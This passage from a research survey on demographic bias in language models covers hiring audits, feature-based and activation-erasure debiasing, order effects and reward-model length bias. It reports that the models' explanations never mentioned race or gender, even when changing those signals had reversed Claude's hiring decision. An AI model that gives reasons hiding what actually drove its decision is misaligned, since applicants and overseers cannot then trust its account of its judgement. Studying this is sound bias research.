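| Race | Those with most effect on race answers for names | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Education | Those with most effect on the answer | +75.5% | |
| Education | Those most correlated with a category | −30.7% | |

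The race result is the best evidence that debiasing can remove a stereotype without removing the knowledge. The gender result is less convincing because the change was small, and most occupations in the test showed no change at all. For a model that calls 90% of engineers men, a 6.1% reduction in divergence would lower that figure only to about 89%.

The results depended heavily on the choice of features. Switching off only the features that both selection methods picked raised race bias by over 95%. On the education task, removing the features with the most effect made the model almost always answer "bachelor's degree", whatever the job required.

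### Hiring tests of current models

Many recent studies ask a language model to judge applicants. They usually adapt the correspondence study from labour economics, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in the name.

The largest of these audits, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), presented 24,024 pairs of profiles for real US job postings to each of 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The models had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points in a large field experiment with human employers. Every later model either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026,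 showed no clear gap by race or gender.

Many individual decisions can change even when the average gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two profiles in a pair different answers in 3,643 cases, about 15% of the total, but the net gap was only 3 points because most of these differences cancelled out. Some of the differences may be responses to particular names rather than to race.

The wording of the task can also create a racial gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from information technology and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four open models had racial gaps of about 2 points or less. Adding Meta's name, location and description of its culture to the prompt raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B to 11 points. The same information produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o,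 Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. The racial gaps all favoured Black candidates, and the gender gaps favoured women. The models' explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal had reversed Claude's decision. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

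Karvonen and Marks then tried a form of linear erasure inside the open models. For race and for gender, they found the direction u in which the model's average activations differ between the two groups, and the midpoint b between the groups along it. At every layer and every token, they moved the activation v to that midpoint:

$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\left(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\right)u_d$$

where d is race or gender. This usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points depending on the model.

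The directions came from artificial prompts that varied the demographic details within fixed scenarios, so race and gender had no built-in correlation with qualifications. In a confounded dataset, the average difference between groups also contains information about the label, so linear erasure can make the label much harder to predict. A poor result for erasure on the skewed tweets may therefore reflect the data used to fit it more than how well it would work in a hiring model.

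### Résumés without names

A résumé can reveal a candidate's ethnicity and gender even without a name. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, made 4,100 résumés for 100 jobs in Singapore and varied only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models could infer ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details. Across 18 models, résumés with details typical of Chinese men tended to rank highest, and those typical of Indian and Malay candidates lowest. When the models scored résumés individually, they rated the versions typical of men above those typical of women in all four ethnic groups. Most name-swap audits of recent models have found the opposite.

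Some of these disparities are small. Tan and colleagues counted how often each group's résumés got the highest score for a job, a strict criterion because a résumé that loses one point fails. The average rate was about 30%, and the best and worst groups differed by about 6 percentage points. Adding or changing a hobby therefore affected the chance of a top score much more than the group the hobby suggested did.

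The languages listed on a résumé revealed ethnicity most clearly, but removing them may not be enough to hide it. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave all 620 Australian résumés the same language entry and varied only the text about community activities and interests. Nine open models still identified the intended group 75.7% of the time on average. With the subtlest clues, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69% across models.

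The models could identify the group, but their scores barely depended on it. Any common difference from the Anglo version was below 0.13 points out of 100. As with leakage in classifiers, a model can represent an attribute without using it. The result does not rule out the disparities in Singapore, because the models, clues and scoring rules were different.

Chen and Xiao also showed that the test format alone can produce a large disparity. When the models had to choose between two résumés, one group's selection rate was 0.39 times that of the Anglo comparison group. The models mostly chose whichever résumé came first. When they were allowed to declare a tie, seven of the nine models did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent disparity disappeared.

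In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found the opposite order effect in four other open models, which chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Two of the models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Auditors who don't present each pair in both orders could easily mistake such an effect for discrimination.

The same study compared Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes with other surnames. It found no significant average difference, but résumés that differed only in surname sometimes received scores as far apart as 55 and 78. Roy and colleagues picked these examples afterwards from many comparisons, so they are better evidence of unstable scores than of caste bias. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports a related problem in résumé summaries written by models. When the name changed, the facts stayed stable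 but the evaluative wording varied in extreme cases, which an average can miss.

Even the direction of gender bias is not settled. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an audit of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women, but suggests the direction may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in job descriptions.

### What a name swap and a TPR gap detect

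A name swap, like the pronoun swap on the biographies, changes one detail and keeps the rest of the text. A TPR gap compares different people, whose texts may differ in many ways. Let R(W, she) be the share of women in an occupation whom a classifier recognises from their biographies as written, and R(W, he) the share it recognises when the same biographies have male names and pronouns. R(M, he) is the share of men it recognises. Then

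$$R(W, \text{she}) - R(M, \text{he}) = \underbrace{R(W, \text{she}) - R(W, \text{he})}_{\text{effect of the swap}} + \underbrace{R(W, \text{he}) - R(M, \text{he})}_{\text{effect of the other text}}$$

Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of the women and 75% of the men, but would recognise 85% of the women if their biographies used male names and pronouns. The TPR gap is 5 points in favour of women, even though being identified as a woman lowers their TPR by 5 points. The other differences between the biographies favour women by 10 points, which more than offsets that penalty.

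*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) measured statistical and causal gender gaps for classifiers trained on the biographies. The two gaps often differed, and for a few occupations, including DJ and pastor, they had opposite signs.

| Test | Needs the correct answer for each text? | What it can miss | What it can wrongly count as bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or pronoun swap | No | Worse treatment of people who write or are described differently | Reactions to a particular name |
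| Swap of hobbies, languages or colleges | No | Any clue the researchers did not vary | Reactions to a detail that is relevant to the job |
| TPR gap | Yes | A penalty that other differences offset | Real differences in specialism or experience |

Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, so hiring studies usually can't calculate a true positive rate and mostly use swap tests instead. A model could pass a name-swap test and still undervalue the kinds of experience that are more common among women. A gap between women's and men's true positive rates on real hiring data could reveal this, but only if the record of who was qualified were fair.

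### The dispute over simple benchmarks

The main argument for the biographies and tweets is that researchers know the label of every text and can set the strength of the confound, so they can measure both how much bias a method removes and how much it reduces accuracy. Karvonen and Marks could show that their edit closed the gap between names and left the overall acceptance rate nearly unchanged, but not that the model still chose the best candidates. To test that kind of judgement, Roy and colleagues had to write résumés with known qualifications and remove those qualifications one by one.

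Karvonen and Marks argue against relying on simple tests, because the models they tested looked nearly unbiased until the prompt contained ordinary details about a company. A debiasing method that passes a test on one prompt or dataset may fail in the same way. Karvonen and Marks also argue that if company details can bring back biases that developers have specifically tried to remove, less studied biases are probably common too.

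Another objection is that the confound in these benchmarks is known in advance. In Shan and Mueller's experiment, the features with the most influence on stereotypes responded to formal and technical language, not to explicit mentions of a group. A list of gendered words would not include such language. Bell and colleagues add that the confound may not be the main problem. On Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from around the world, image models do worse on photographs from some regions, but K is low, so methods that remove shortcuts may do little to help.

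Critics of the nurse and professor test proposed reward models as a harder case. These models score a language model's answers during training and tend to favour long ones. Length itself is a poor reason to prefer an answer, but the confound is partly legitimate, since the extra content sometimes makes a longer answer better. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested a simple length penalty in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. With one reward model, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 59.6% on pairs where the more elaborate answer was worse, but fell from 88.4% to 82.4% on pairs where the more elaborate one was better.

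Their own method, which edits fewer than 2% of the model's neurons, avoided the loss but left accuracy on the difficult pairs at 49.0%. Shinoda and colleagues also found no correlation between average accuracy on the reward benchmarks and the quality of the language models trained on the reward models' ratings. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored highest on both benchmarks, yet a language model trained on its ratings did slightly worse in one comparison than one trained on the ratings of an edited 2-billion-parameter model.

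Simple benchmarks are therefore more useful for showing that a method is faulty than for showing that it works. If a method leaves a known, labelled shortcut in place, there is little reason to trust it with an unknown one, unless the benchmark withholds data that would be available in practice. Success is weaker evidence because the researcher has already identified the attribute and decided that it is irrelevant.

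In real hiring, that decision can be difficult. Tan and colleagues note that a robotics club membership may suggest both a candidate's gender and a useful interest in technology. They doubt that relevance explains their results, because groups ranked similarly in male-dominated and female-dominated occupations, and they had excluded jobs that required a particular language. But for a job that does require Tamil, a screening model should favour applicants who speak it, even though this favours one ethnic group. Removing every trace of ethnicity would also remove that qualification, and a model that scored all versions of a résumé equally would be wrong.
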